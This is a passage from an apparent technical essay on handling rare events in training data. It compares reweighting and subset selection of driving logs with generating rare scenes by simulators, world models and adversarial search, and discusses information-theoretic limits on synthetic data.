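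Weights can take a long time to lose their effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for straight boundaries that the weights change how fast training approaches the final boundary but not the boundary itself. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks inversely with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. When no boundary can separate the data perfectly, the weights do have a lasting effect. In one of Byrd and Lipton's tests, on a language model that engineers normally fine-tune for three or four passes, the share of predictions for each answer took more than 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights.

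Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the standard loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only by step 183. With a reweighted loss, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training eventually reach the same result. A developer who stops early therefore benefits from reweighting, but has to know when to stop.

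Several groups have looked for a more lasting fix. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is the margin. A weight of 500 then gives a loss of 500/z, which is the same as dividing the margin by 500, however large the margins grow. On imbalanced image datasets, their loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9% in test accuracy. But in their theory, the weights should be much larger than the usual ratio. In the case they analysed, the weight for a 10-to-1 imbalance should be about 1,000, so the weight no longer follows from the target distribution alone.

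L2 regularisation, a common technique that penalises large parameters, also restores some of the effect of reweighting by limiting how far the margins can grow. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfying because the influence of an example's weight then depends on an unrelated setting. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a way round the problem: retraining only the last layer of the network, with too few parameters to fit every example.

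The simplest fix is to change the data. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples of one class instead of changing its weight, the network's predictions did shift and stayed that way. They suggest this as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. It would not work well for the 10,000 records above, because balancing them this way would leave only ten rare records and ten common ones.

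All of this applies to networks that fit every training example. A model that learns to drive from millions of varied recordings may never fit them all, and the Waymo experiments below include a case where reweighting had a large effect.

### Choosing which examples to keep

Removing common records at random is the crudest form of subset selection. More careful methods try to work out which records teach the model something. The usual procedure has four steps:

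1. Train a trial model briefly on all the data.
2. Use it to score every example by difficulty or influence.
3. Rank the examples and keep a chosen share.
4. Train a new model from scratch on that share.

Researchers have proposed many scores for training examples. One averages the size of the error that about ten briefly trained networks make on an example. Another counts how often a network gets the example right and later gets it wrong during training. A *memorisation score* measures how much less likely the model is to get an example right if that example is left out of training. A lone flood in a log of dry roads should score high on this measure, because the log has no similar examples to learn from. An *influence score* measures how much training on an example helps the model with test cases.

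Error usually falls slowly as data grow, so cutting it from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) used a mathematical model of a simple classifier to show that selecting data well could make error fall much faster. The best selection depended on how much data there was. Keeping the hard examples was better when data were plentiful, since the model learns the basics easily anyway. When data were scarce, it was better to keep the easy examples, because the model has to learn the basics before it can learn the exceptions. They found the same switch in a neural network trained on small photographs.

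"Beyond neural scaling laws" reports that 20% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, can be discarded without losing accuracy. The images are selected using a new score that needs no labels. The method groups similar images and counts an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group.

Their theory also shows that the gain from selection depends on how accurate the score is. If the trial model's boundary is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic and argues that selection by score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

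Every score that Sorscher and colleagues tested made class imbalance worse, and accuracy suffered until they partly rebalanced the classes. A developer who keeps only the "hard" examples might therefore lose rare ones. Difficulty and rarity overlap, but a rare kind of road sign may be easy, and a night scene with a mislabelled car is hard without necessarily being rare.

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analysed a linear classifier whose training labels come from a source that may differ from the truth. It compared random selection with keeping the hard examples in four situations, combining little or plentiful data with good or poor labels. Keeping a small, hard subset gave the lowest error only when data were plentiful and the labels good. Keeping everything was best in the other three situations. The paper also proved that, with plentiful data,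 a poor label source and an excellent selector, the best subset of a given size consists of easy examples.

In an ImageNet test of this idea, a trained model labeled the examples and chose which to keep. Keeping the easy ones worked better when that model had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

Dohmatob and colleagues use the same theory to explain puzzling results from language models that other teams trained on worked solutions to maths problems. On a US school competition, a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples solved 56.7% of the problems, while one trained on 114,000 solved 50.2%. On the hardest questions the pattern mostly reversed, with models solving 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000, 47.9% with 114,000 and 64.9% with a million. The datasets differed in more than size, so this is suggestive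 at best. If the pattern holds, a small selected dataset can raise the average score, but the hardest cases, which are the ones that matter here, still need more data.

### The hardest tenth of Waymo's logs

Driving logs are a good place to try selection because they are huge and repetitive. Bronstein and colleagues at Waymo had more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into over five million ten-second clips. Waymo's engineers routinely replay such clips in simulation to see whether a new version of the driving software would crash. The researchers used the results of earlier replays to train a *difficulty model*, which predicts how likely a clip is to lead to a crash or near miss. They trained it on 5,600 clips whose replays had gone badly and 80,000 whose replays had not. They then sorted the training clips into ten equal bands by predicted difficulty.

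Next they trained a separate driving planner on each selection and tested each planner in simulation on 20,000 ordinary clips. Each figure below is the percentage of test clips in which the event happened, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training clips | Collision | Left the route | Left the road | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46 | 1.38 | 0.73 | 3.33 |
| Random tenth | 1.50 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 3.28 |
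| Easiest tenth | 4.15 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 5.91 |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 3.10 |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39 | 1.53 | 0.99 | 3.66 |
| Graded mix, a tenth in total | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 2.92 |

Training on the random tenth worked as well as training on the full set, so the other 90% of the data added nothing measurable. Training on the hardest tenth cut collisions by about 16% compared with using everything, but the difference is less than two standard errors, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The model trained on the hardest tenth also covered only 78% of the logged car's distance, against 81%, which may be a sign of over-caution. On the easier clips it did no better than the model trained on the random tenth, and sometimes worse, especially at staying on the route and on the road.

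The graded mix began with equal shares of all ten bands and shifted towards the hard ones. By my calculation from its published schedule, the hardest band made up about a third of the mix by the end and the easiest about 1%. This version had the fewest failures overall in the table. The study's headline claim of 15% fewer collisions and 14% better route-keeping fits this version, not the one trained only on the hardest tenth.

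These results come from a research planner in simulation. A collision in 1.46% of ten-second clips is about one every 11 minutes, far more often than Waymo's cars collide on the road. In most of the tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements, but the benefit remained in a further test where some of them could react.

Bronstein and colleagues tested importance weights in an experiment in the appendix. They first sampled clips from a band more often the worse the planner was doing on that band. The hardest band soon made up at least 75% of the training clips, and collisions fell to 1.06%, the lowest figure in the study. They then added importance weights to cancel the oversampling, so that the weighted loss again matched the natural mix. Collisions rose to 1.47% with a partial correction and to 1.99% with the full correction, which was worse than training on a random tenth.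 So weights can matter a great deal in a large network, at least over a training run of this length. Cancelling the emphasis on hard clips probably caused part of the increase in collisions, and noise from the uneven weights may also have contributed.

Unlike a search for named situations, such as the one Xu and colleagues did at Waymo with eleven headings, difficulty scores don't require anyone to list the situations in advance. But a score can only reflect the difficulty model's input. This model used top-down diagrams of the road layout and the vehicles' paths, so a flooded street would look the same as a dry one unless the water changed how people drove.

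### Newer work on driving data

Later studies have refined how developers choose clips. In *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a planner trained on 30% of the public nuScenes dataset came close to one trained on all of it. *FactorDrive* (2026) trains a planner, tests it on the entire training set, and then continues training it only on the scenes it still handles badly. *nuReasoning* (2026) combines automatic difficulty ratings with human review to build a set of 20,000 unusual clips. Experts confirmed about 82% of the candidates that passed the automatic screening as meaningful rare events.

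Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide the data into domains instead of scoring each clip. They estimate how much more data from each domain would improve each measure of driving quality, and keep adding data from the domain with the largest expected gain. On a combined score for obeying driving rules, their method beat a range of alternatives with up to 80% less data. Estimating each measure separately addresses a weakness of single difficulty scores, since a clip that helps a planner avoid collisions may not help it stay in its lane.

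Selection can also guide the collection of new data. Bronstein and colleagues suggest using difficulty scores to find places where hard situations cluster, sending more cars there, and keeping the most useful logs when storage is limited. This could work well for situations that are merely uncommon, and searching a larger archive may turn up more of them.

Selecting or reweighting real data helps much less with events the fleet has never encountered. If a log contains no deep floods, selecting its hardest tenth won't add any. Sorscher and colleagues contrast pruning, which chooses from a fixed set of examples, with older research in which the learner could design any new example.

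## The case for generating rare situations

Supporters of generators want the freedom to design new examples. A fleet that meets a deep flood once in every 100,000 scenes has to record about eight million scenes to collect the 80 floods in the first example. With a simulator, 80 floods take 80 runs, and the developer can set how often floods appear in training. *Learning To Simulate* makes this argument against subset selection, stating that a system that creates its own data is not tied to how often each situation occurred during data collection.

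A generator also lets an engineer change one thing at a time. In a driving log, deep water tends to come with dark skies, slow traffic and nervous drivers, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the software's error. In a simulator, an engineer can render the same street with 10, 20 and 40 cm of water, changing nothing else. The engineer sets the water depth and so knows the correct label, while a reviewer watching a recording has to estimate it. A simulator can also generate dangerous events, such as a child running out from behind a van, without anyone getting hurt.

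Generating rare situations takes little computing compared with the driving it replaces. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turned ordinary recordings into near-collisions with about 19.5 minutes of processing per usable scene, or roughly 33 hours for a hundred. A simulated near-collision is not a fatal crash, but 33 hours of processing is very little compared with Liu and Feng's 10 billion miles of driving.

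The developer still has to specify which situation to generate. They can write it as a program, describe it to a learned model, or have a computer search for it.

### Writing the scene down

*Scenic* is a programming language for describing scenes to generate with a simulator. In *Scenic*, the word "Car" puts a car at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic. A further phrase can place it 20 to 40 metres ahead of the camera or turn it a few degrees off the lane. Each run draws new values within those ranges, so a few lines of code can produce many different scenes. A simulator then turns each scene into an image. The *Scenic* car-detection experiments used the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

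Their program for partly hidden cars places one car in view and a second 4 to 10 metres beyond it, shifted sideways by 1.25 to 2.75 metres so that part of it still shows. They compared its images with an existing set from the same game, which other researchers had made by taking screenshots while the game's AI drove around at random. That set resembles a fleet's log, since it contains whatever the car happened to pass. The designers trained a car detector on 5,000 of those screenshots, then replaced 250 of them with images from their program and trained it again. In the results below, precision is the percentage of the detector's reported cars that were correct, and recall is the percentage of actual cars that it found.

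| Training images | Ordinary scenes: precision | Ordinary scenes: recall | Overlapping cars: precision | Overlapping cars: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 screenshots | 72.9 | 37.1 | 62.8 | 65.7 |
| 4,750 screenshots and 250 written scenes | 73.1 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 67.3 |

Changing 5% of the training images raised precision on overlapping cars by about six points without reducing performance on ordinary scenes. These figures are averages over eight training runs, and precision on overlapping cars varied by several points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The test images also came from the game, so the experiment shows that changing the mix helps within a simulated world but gives little evidence about real streets.

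A second experiment made more use of the control a program gives. The detector had mistaken one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, for three. The designers wrote nine programs based on that image, each fixing some features and varying others, and generated 150 images from each. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, while changing only the background left it at 50.5%. After further variations, they concluded that the car's distance from the camera and the viewing angle also mattered.

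The designers then replaced a tenth of the detector's 4,000 training images. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image lowered precision on the original test from 82.9% to 78.7%, while using newly generated scenes of cars close to the camera raised it from 82.9% to 87.4%, with recall about a point lower. Weiss's objection to copying a rare record applied to the copies. The generator avoided this problem by producing hundreds of different examples of the same failure.

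### Describing the scene to a learned model

A *Scenic* program can only arrange objects that the simulator already contains, so somebody has to build each one. A world model that has learned from video can produce objects that no engineer has modelled. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo introduced in February 2026, offers three kinds of control:

- **Driving actions.** An engineer can change what the car does in a recorded scene, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually gave way.
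- **Scene layout.** An engineer can move other road users, change the traffic signals or alter the road.
- **Language.** A typed request can change the weather or time of day, or create an entire scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a tumbleweed the size of a car.

Waymo's model generates the images a car's cameras would record, along with matching readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone footage into the same kinds of data. Waymo contrasts it with simulators that reconstruct a recorded street in 3D, whose images break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route because no camera recorded the street from there.

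Waymo's most ambitious claim is that its model can apply knowledge from general video to driving simulation. According to the company, most driving simulators learn only from the road data that their developers collect, which limits them to what a fleet has seen. Waymo instead started from Genie 3, which had learned from general video, and trained it further to carry that knowledge over into lidar. If this works, the model could simulate a flood even if the fleet has never encountered one, as long as enough people have filmed floods. Google DeepMind has since introduced a successor to Genie 3, which adds sound and more advanced physics, according to *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026).

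In its post, Waymo reports no measured gain in safety from training on such scenes. It gives no collision rates, in simulation or on the road, for software trained with and without them. Waymo also presents the rare scenes as a tougher safety benchmark, so they are partly meant for testing.

Other Waymo publications explain the method but don't include that comparison. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic", a set of models that searches driving logs for problematic scenes and gives feedback on the driving. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for *closed-loop* simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to what the car does. In a replayed recording, a driver who cut in will cut in again however the car responds. Waymo says closed-loop simulation improves its driving in rare events but gives no figure for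 the improvement.

*M4World* (2026) tests a driving world model on a rare object, trucks hauling trees. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of them. The researchers adapted the world model with a small number of clips, generated 500 ten-second clips of such trucks and added them to the training set, a 1% increase in data. The detector then found 69.7% of the trucks, while its score on the regular test set rose only from 66.7% to 66.8%. The test covered one kind of object, already known to be a problem, and measured whether the detector found the truck, not whether a car could drive safely around it.

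### Searching for an outcome

Sometimes an engineer knows which outcome is dangerous but not what would cause it. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from ordinary Atlantic hurricanes and searched for small changes in the weather that would have turned them into storms like Hurricane Sandy, which swung west into the US East Coast in 2012. Their main example was Hurricane Fiona, which went north to Canada in 2022.

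The search relied on NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physics equations with learned corrections. NeuralGCM is *differentiable*, which means that a computer can work backwards from a forecast to calculate how each starting value affected it. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a model. Hakim and Agrawal left the model alone and adjusted the weather at the start of the forecast, in four steps:

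1. Run a 48-hour forecast from the recorded weather.
2. Calculate a loss that measures how far the result is from the wanted storm.
3. Work backwards to find which small changes to the starting weather would reduce the loss.
4. Make those changes and repeat, 1,000 times in all.

The loss has three parts:

J = (h − g)² + α · (mean squared change in starting temperatures) + β · (mean squared jump in the first hour)

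Here h is the height of the 1,000 hPa pressure level at the point on the coast. This height falls as a storm deepens, and g is a very low target for it. The second term keeps the starting weather close to what really happened. The third discourages noisy starting conditions that the atmosphere would smooth out almost immediately.

In the unaltered forecast, Fiona stayed on its northern path with a central pressure of 976 hPa. After the search, it turned sharply west and reached 919 hPa off the mid-Atlantic coast, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. Most of the difference came from a trough in the jet stream, hundreds of kilometres away, that merged with the hurricane. Changes to the hurricane alone produced a storm much like the original. The same procedure worked on four other hurricanes, with final pressures between 922 and 936 hPa.

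Hakim and Agrawal also tried 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures, with the same average size as the changes the search made. None of them produced a storm remotely like the one from the search. This is the strongest argument for searching, because a developer who relied on random changes would have run 1,000 forecasts and still had no example of such a storm.

The storm's strength also depends on the penalty α, whose value Hakim and Agrawal call arbitrary. The storm reached about 940 hPa with the penalty five times as strong, and 896 hPa with no penalty. To check plausibility, they compared the cold air in the trough with weather balloon records. At −22 °C, it was a degree colder than the coldest reading for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia, where records go back to 1963. The storm is therefore near the edge of what the observations support, and the method does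 not estimate how likely it is.

The coarse grid is a more serious weakness. Each cell is 2.8 degrees wide, about 300 km at the equator, so the model cannot represent the core of a hurricane. The real Fiona had a pressure of about 930 to 935 hPa during those two days, far below the 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast. Finer versions of NeuralGCM started from the same altered weather produced storms of 927 and 929 hPa, still deeper than Sandy, but they do not properly resolve the core either. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data but leave that experiment to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the storms from this search would help a model like the one Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones.

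### Searching for a model's weak points

A search can also target the cases that the model being trained handles worst. *Learning Where to Simulate* (Cesar, Dymchenko et al., 2026) did this for *surrogates*, fast neural networks that imitate slow physics solvers. Each solver run needed up to 308 settings, such as a fluid's viscosity and starting pattern. Most settings produced easy cases, so a surrogate trained on randomly chosen runs did well on average but badly on the hardest cases.

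Their system trained a small generative model alongside the surrogate. It learned which settings went with large errors, then proposed similar ones for the next solver runs. Two safeguards kept it from concentrating on one difficulty. Some runs still used random settings, and importance weights corrected for settings the system had oversampled earlier in training.

Cesar and colleagues tested three kinds of physics with three surrogate designs, giving every method the same 10,000 solver runs. The largest error was lower than with random settings by a factor of 1.64 on average and up to 2.13. The error at the 99th percentile, which only 1% of test cases exceed, was lower by a factor of 1.42 on average. Mean error was about 3% worse overall, ranging from 19% worse to 11% better. The mean changed little because the hard cases made up only a small part of the test set.

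The experiment came close to a direct comparison of selecting and generating. The selection methods paused after every 1,000 runs, scored 5,000 random combinations of settings and kept 1,000. Their gains on the hardest cases were smaller and less consistent than the generative method's, and one of them added about 10% to training time, compared with 0.2% for generation. With 308 settings, 5,000 combinations cover very little of the space.

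These results are unusually clear because the surrogate was meant to copy the solver, so the solver's output was correct by definition. Driving software, however, has to work on real streets, which a simulator only approximates.

### Simulated deer and real photographs

*Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019) provides early evidence, from a careful test, that simulated rare cases help with real ones. The study used camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. Sightings of endangered species matter a great deal, but there are few photographs to learn from. Deer served as a stand-in for a rare species because only 44 of the 13,553 training images showed deer, while other cameras had taken thousands of deer images for testing. Beery and colleagues also removed animals from the general photographs used to pretrain the classifier,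 so that it would not have already learned to recognize deer.

The researchers placed 3D models of deer in two simulated forests, varying the animals' poses, the light and the surroundings. They then tested the classifier on real photographs from cameras not used in training, where its error on deer started at about 78%.

| Added to the training set | Error on deer, new locations | Error on other animals |
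|---|---|---|
| 120 simulated images | down 28% | up less than 0.5% |
| 100,000 simulated images | down 39% | up less than 0.5% |
| 1.4 million simulated images | down 88% | up 13% |
| 50,000 simulated images and 50,000 with real deer pasted in | down 54% | up less than 2% |

The first 120 images produced most of the improvement, and increasing the number to 100,000 added much less. The dramatic result at 1.4 million images is misleading because the classifier was by then labelling many other animals as deer. The next most common animal, the opossum, had 2,514 training images.

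Showing the classifier the 44 real deer images repeatedly did worse than leaving the imbalance alone, because the classifier memorised them. The last row of the table is for images made by cutting the 44 deer out of their photographs and pasting them onto real scenes without animals. These images worked very well, but some of the backgrounds came from the test locations, an advantage that the purely simulated forests lacked.

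Variety mattered as well as quantity. Among sets of 100,000 simulated images, one that varied everything worked better than those that varied only the pose, the light or the deer model. Adding night scenes helped most, since about half of the real photographs were taken at night. Training on simulated deer helped the classifier recognise more real deer, even though its internal representations kept the two almost entirely separate. At cameras it had been trained on, however, the simulated images made it worse at spotting deer. The same animals kept returning to the same places there, so memorising had worked well.

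### Letting results set the mix

Beery and colleagues suggested starting with small sets of simulated images and adjusting the amounts by trial. *Learning To Simulate* automates that process. Its authors write ψ for the simulator's settings, such as the probability of a car on each stretch of road or the mix of weather, and θ for the parameters of the model in training. They look for

ψ* = argmin L_val(θ*(ψ)), where θ*(ψ) = argmin L_sim(θ, ψ)

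The second part is ordinary training on simulated data, with loss L_sim. The first part chooses the simulator settings whose trained model has the lowest loss, L_val, on a separate set of validation examples. The computer tries several settings, generates a dataset from each, trains a model on each dataset and scores the model. It then shifts towards the settings that scored best and repeats.

This procedure does not reward a simulator for resembling reality, and in some experiments the best training data was not the most realistic. In a toy problem, each of two classes of points formed three clusters, but the simulator could produce only two per class. A classifier trained on the simulator's points reached 99.6% accuracy, against 99.5% for one trained on points from the true distribution. A classifier needs to learn only the boundary between the classes, and distorted data can work as well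 for that as faithful data. In a harder task, marking which pixels of simulated street scenes belonged to cars, training data made with the learned settings gave better results than data made with the settings that had produced the validation scenes.

On real photographs, the gap between simulation and reality had the largest effect on performance. Models were scored by the area where predicted and true car pixels overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Models trained on simulated images scored 0.480 with random simulator settings and 0.579 with learned ones, while the same network scored 0.778 after training on 982 real labelled photographs. Learned settings made the simulator more useful, but for an object as common as a car, a modest amount of real data helped much more.

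The method also needs real examples of the situations the developer cares about. If the validation set contains no floods, a simulator setting that produces floods cannot raise the score by improving performance on them. If it contains one flood among a thousand dry roads, that improvement will barely affect the score. The developer therefore has to build or weight the validation set to match the target distribution, which again requires judging how much severe situations should count.

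*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) continues this line of work by using competition between strategies to discover the distribution of training scenarios. It argues that methods that keep generating the hardest possible scenes can bias training towards worst cases without showing which sequences of scenarios lead to lasting improvements in driving.

### Recent tests on collisions

Several groups have measured how training in generated scenes affects a driving planner. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that further training inside a world model lowered a planner's collision rate and raised the share of scenarios it completed, in closed-loop simulations of held-out scenes. Such training depends on the world model showing a crash when one would really happen, but *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found that models trained on safe driving logs often predicted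 a harmless outcome moments before a real collision.

Theocharous and colleagues avoided this problem by planning the dangerous movement with geometry instead of a learned model. They began with 53 ordinary scenes from the nuScenes dataset and reconstructed each in 3D so that they could move individual vehicles. Their software picked a vehicle and planned a path that would make it collide with the recording car if that car kept to its original route. It also planned an escape for the recording car by steering or braking, which became the label. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 gave a feasible path. The researchers chose a varied set of 259 to render, and 188 passed the quality checks.

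*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) inserts road users to create situations that the driving logs lack. It contrasts this with World Engine, which starts from failure-prone events already in the logs and generates variations on them. World Engine is therefore closer to a combination of selection and generation.

Theocharous and colleagues further trained two existing planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on a mix of 100 generated scenes and 100 ordinary ones. They then ran each version through 2,000 simulated near-collisions on an independent benchmark that uses different rendering software.

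| Planner | Collisions before | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, all cases | 52.7% | 28.2% |
| SparseDrive, stationary obstacle | 56.3% | 19.7% |
| UniAD, all cases | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| UniAD, stationary obstacle | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| UniAD, oncoming vehicle | 90.2% | 94.0% |

SparseDrive's collision rate fell by almost half. This result is slightly biased in its favour, because the researchers kept the version with the best closed-loop results, from the second of five training passes. They also didn't train a version further on the ordinary scenes alone, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the generated ones. The planner also got worse at normal driving. On the standard nuScenes test, its planned position three seconds ahead was 1.62 metres from the human driver's, up from 0.95.

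UniAD barely improved overall, although it had learned the generated manoeuvres well. On 20 held-out generated scenes, its distance from the planned escape route after three seconds fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres. Copying an escape route from a fixed recording is easier than finding one while the car's own choices change the scene. Theocharous and colleagues suspect that SparseDrive did better because it chooses from a set of possible manoeuvres, to which they had added nine evasive ones. Without further training, the larger set raised collisions to 57.0%. They did not test their explanation on UniAD, so it is still unclear why the same hundred scenes may help one planner a great deal and another hardly at all.

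## Whether a generator can supply what its training data lacks

Beery's simulated deer came from 3D models, and Theocharous and colleagues used geometry to plan their near-collisions, so both used information besides the recordings. A generator trained only on data has no such additional source. Critics argue that it can only produce an altered version of its training data, and that other developers would do better to get the original data.

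### The data processing inequality

The objection rests on the *data processing inequality*, the theorem in information theory that no calculation on a set of observations can add information about whatever produced them. Suppose a developer trains a generator only on the 1,000 road records from the first example, which contain no deep floods, and then asks it for a car in half a metre of water. The generator may show the car driving through or stalling. The result depends on patterns in the records of shallower water and on the generator's random starting numbers, not on how any real car behaved in deep water.

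Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write the argument out for synthetic training data. Let W stand for the facts about the world that a model should learn, D for the dataset, and S for examples from a generator trained on D alone. The *mutual information* I(W; D) measures how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about W. Since S depends on the world only through D, the three form a chain:

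W → D → S

The information that D and S hold together can be split up in two ways:

I(W; D, S) = I(W; D) + I(W; S | D)

I(W; D, S) = I(W; S) + I(W; D | S)

The term I(W; S | D) is what the generated examples add for someone who already has the dataset. It is zero, because S contains nothing about the world that did not pass through D. The last term, I(W; D | S), can't be negative, so it follows that

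I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

The first line also shows that generated examples, however many, add no information to the real data.

*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* proves the same result for Fisher information, which limits how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated. Ten of the 1,000 road records show a shallow flood, so the developer would estimate the flood rate at 1%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. Suppose a generator trained on those records produces another 99,000, about 1% of them floods. An analyst who treated all 100,000 records as real would report a standard error of 0.03 points. The true standard error would still be about 0.3 points, because the new records only repeat the original estimate.

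The theorem concerns only the amount of information in a dataset, and a dataset can hold some information about an event that it does not contain. The theorem also does not imply that a neural network will learn best from the raw data. Developers who train image classifiers often add rotated copies of each picture, which contain nothing new about the world but teach the network that a rotated object is still the same object. That knowledge came from the developer, who could also have built it into the network's design. A generator could likewise make existing information easier to learn, and researchers can test whether it does.

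### Retrieved images against generated ones

One earlier result seemed to show a large benefit from generated images. A classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, did better than one trained on LAION-2B, the collection of about two billion captioned web images that Stable Diffusion had itself learned from. But Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, pointed out that the generated images were also aimed at the task, while LAION-2B is a general collection, so the comparison can't separate the effect of synthetic images from the effect of targeting. A fair test would compare the generated images with real images from LAION-2B chosen for the same task.

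They ran that test on five kinds of recognition task: everyday objects, textures, aircraft models, car models and flowers. In each case they started with CLIP, an image model that had already learned from LAION-2B, and trained it further on one of two datasets:

1. **Generated images.** A language model wrote captions for each category, such as "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom", and Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned them into pictures.
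2. **Retrieved images.** The researchers searched LAION-2B for real images, either by looking for the category's name in the caption or by using CLIP to find images and captions with a similar meaning.

The researchers filtered both datasets the same way, keeping the 30% of images in each category that best matched its name. The table gives the results for aircraft. Accuracy is that of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier they trained on top of the adapted model using labelled aircraft photographs.

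| Images used for further training | Aircraft accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Training on 500,000 generated images gave about the same linear probe accuracy, 72%, as training on 15,000 retrieved ones, or about 33 generated images for each retrieved image. If that ratio held, matching all 139,000 retrieved images would take nearly five million generated ones, though Geng and colleagues doubt that adding generated images would keep improving accuracy indefinitely. The 500,000 generated images were still less useful than the 15,000 retrieved ones when the model had to name aircraft without any labelled examples. It got 39.5% right after training on the retrieved images and 28.9% after training on the generated ones.

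Aircraft were the best case for generated images. On textures, accuracy without labelled examples rose from 56.3% to 59.6% with 110,000 generated images but fell with more. On everyday objects, cars and flowers, generated images sometimes made the model worse. Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five tasks.

To find out why, Geng and colleagues made hybrid images by adding random noise to the retrieved photographs and having Stable Diffusion remove it. This kept most of the content but introduced the generator's blurs and distortions. Even a little noise lowered accuracy on aircraft, while accuracy on everyday objects changed little until the noise was fairly strong. At that strength, the hybrids still gave higher accuracy than fully generated images, so visual artifacts explain only part of the gap. The rest comes from errors in what the images depict. For example, a real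 Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often got the engines or wheels wrong.

Adding generated aircraft images to the 139,000 retrieved ones gave higher accuracy than generated images alone, but clearly lower accuracy than retrieved images alone. So either the generated images contained nothing useful that the retrieved ones lacked, or they did not contain enough to make up for their errors.

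This study is the most direct evidence that selection beats generation, and it fits the inequality well. It is also relevant to rare cases, since 139,000 images are only about 0.007% of LAION-2B. But these cases were rare within an enormous archive, and retrieval would have returned nothing if LAION-2B had contained no aircraft. The study also used only Stable Diffusion versions 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, because they were the only modern text-to-image models at the time whose training data was open to search.

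### Newer generators

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that newer image generators tended to produce worse training data, even though generators have improved greatly since Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022. The researchers used each of thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make 100,000 pictures covering 200 kinds of object, giving the generator only the object's name. They trained a classifier from scratch on each set and tested it on real photographs. A classifier trained on real images got 73.0% right. Classifiers trained on generated images did worse, and their accuracy tended to fall as the generators got newer. Object detectors showed the same decline, scoring 20.2 out of 100 after training on real images, 11.9 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 3.1 on images from Qwen-Image, released in August 2025.

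The newer generators followed instructions better and made more attractive pictures, but the pictures were too similar and had poor fine texture. A classifier trained on real photographs recognised the generated pictures easily, but one trained on generated pictures did badly on real photographs. This matters for rare cases because a generator that returns the same picture each time leaves out the unusual versions, even if its training data contained them.

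Detailed captions helped a good deal, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues wrote them by having a language model describe real images from the training set, which a developer with no real examples could not do. Newer generators do not always give worse training data. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (2025) compares three versions of Stable Diffusion after further training on the user's own images. Version 2.0 gave better training data than the older 1.5 and the newer SDXL.

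Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with retrieval using a generator from 2025 or 2026, and an outsider can't do so without access to the generator's training data. The newer results give no reason to think that generation has caught up with retrieval, at least for image classification with simple prompts. They don't show how well a closed commercial model, or a generator steered towards the examples a classifier most needs, would do.

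### Guidance as selection from an unlimited pool

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of steering in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*. Their derivation also shows that generation and selection are closely related.

A developer could generate a large pool of images, keep the informative ones and throw the rest away. Call the distribution of the whole pool P and the distribution of the images that survive Q. Then

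dQ = π dP

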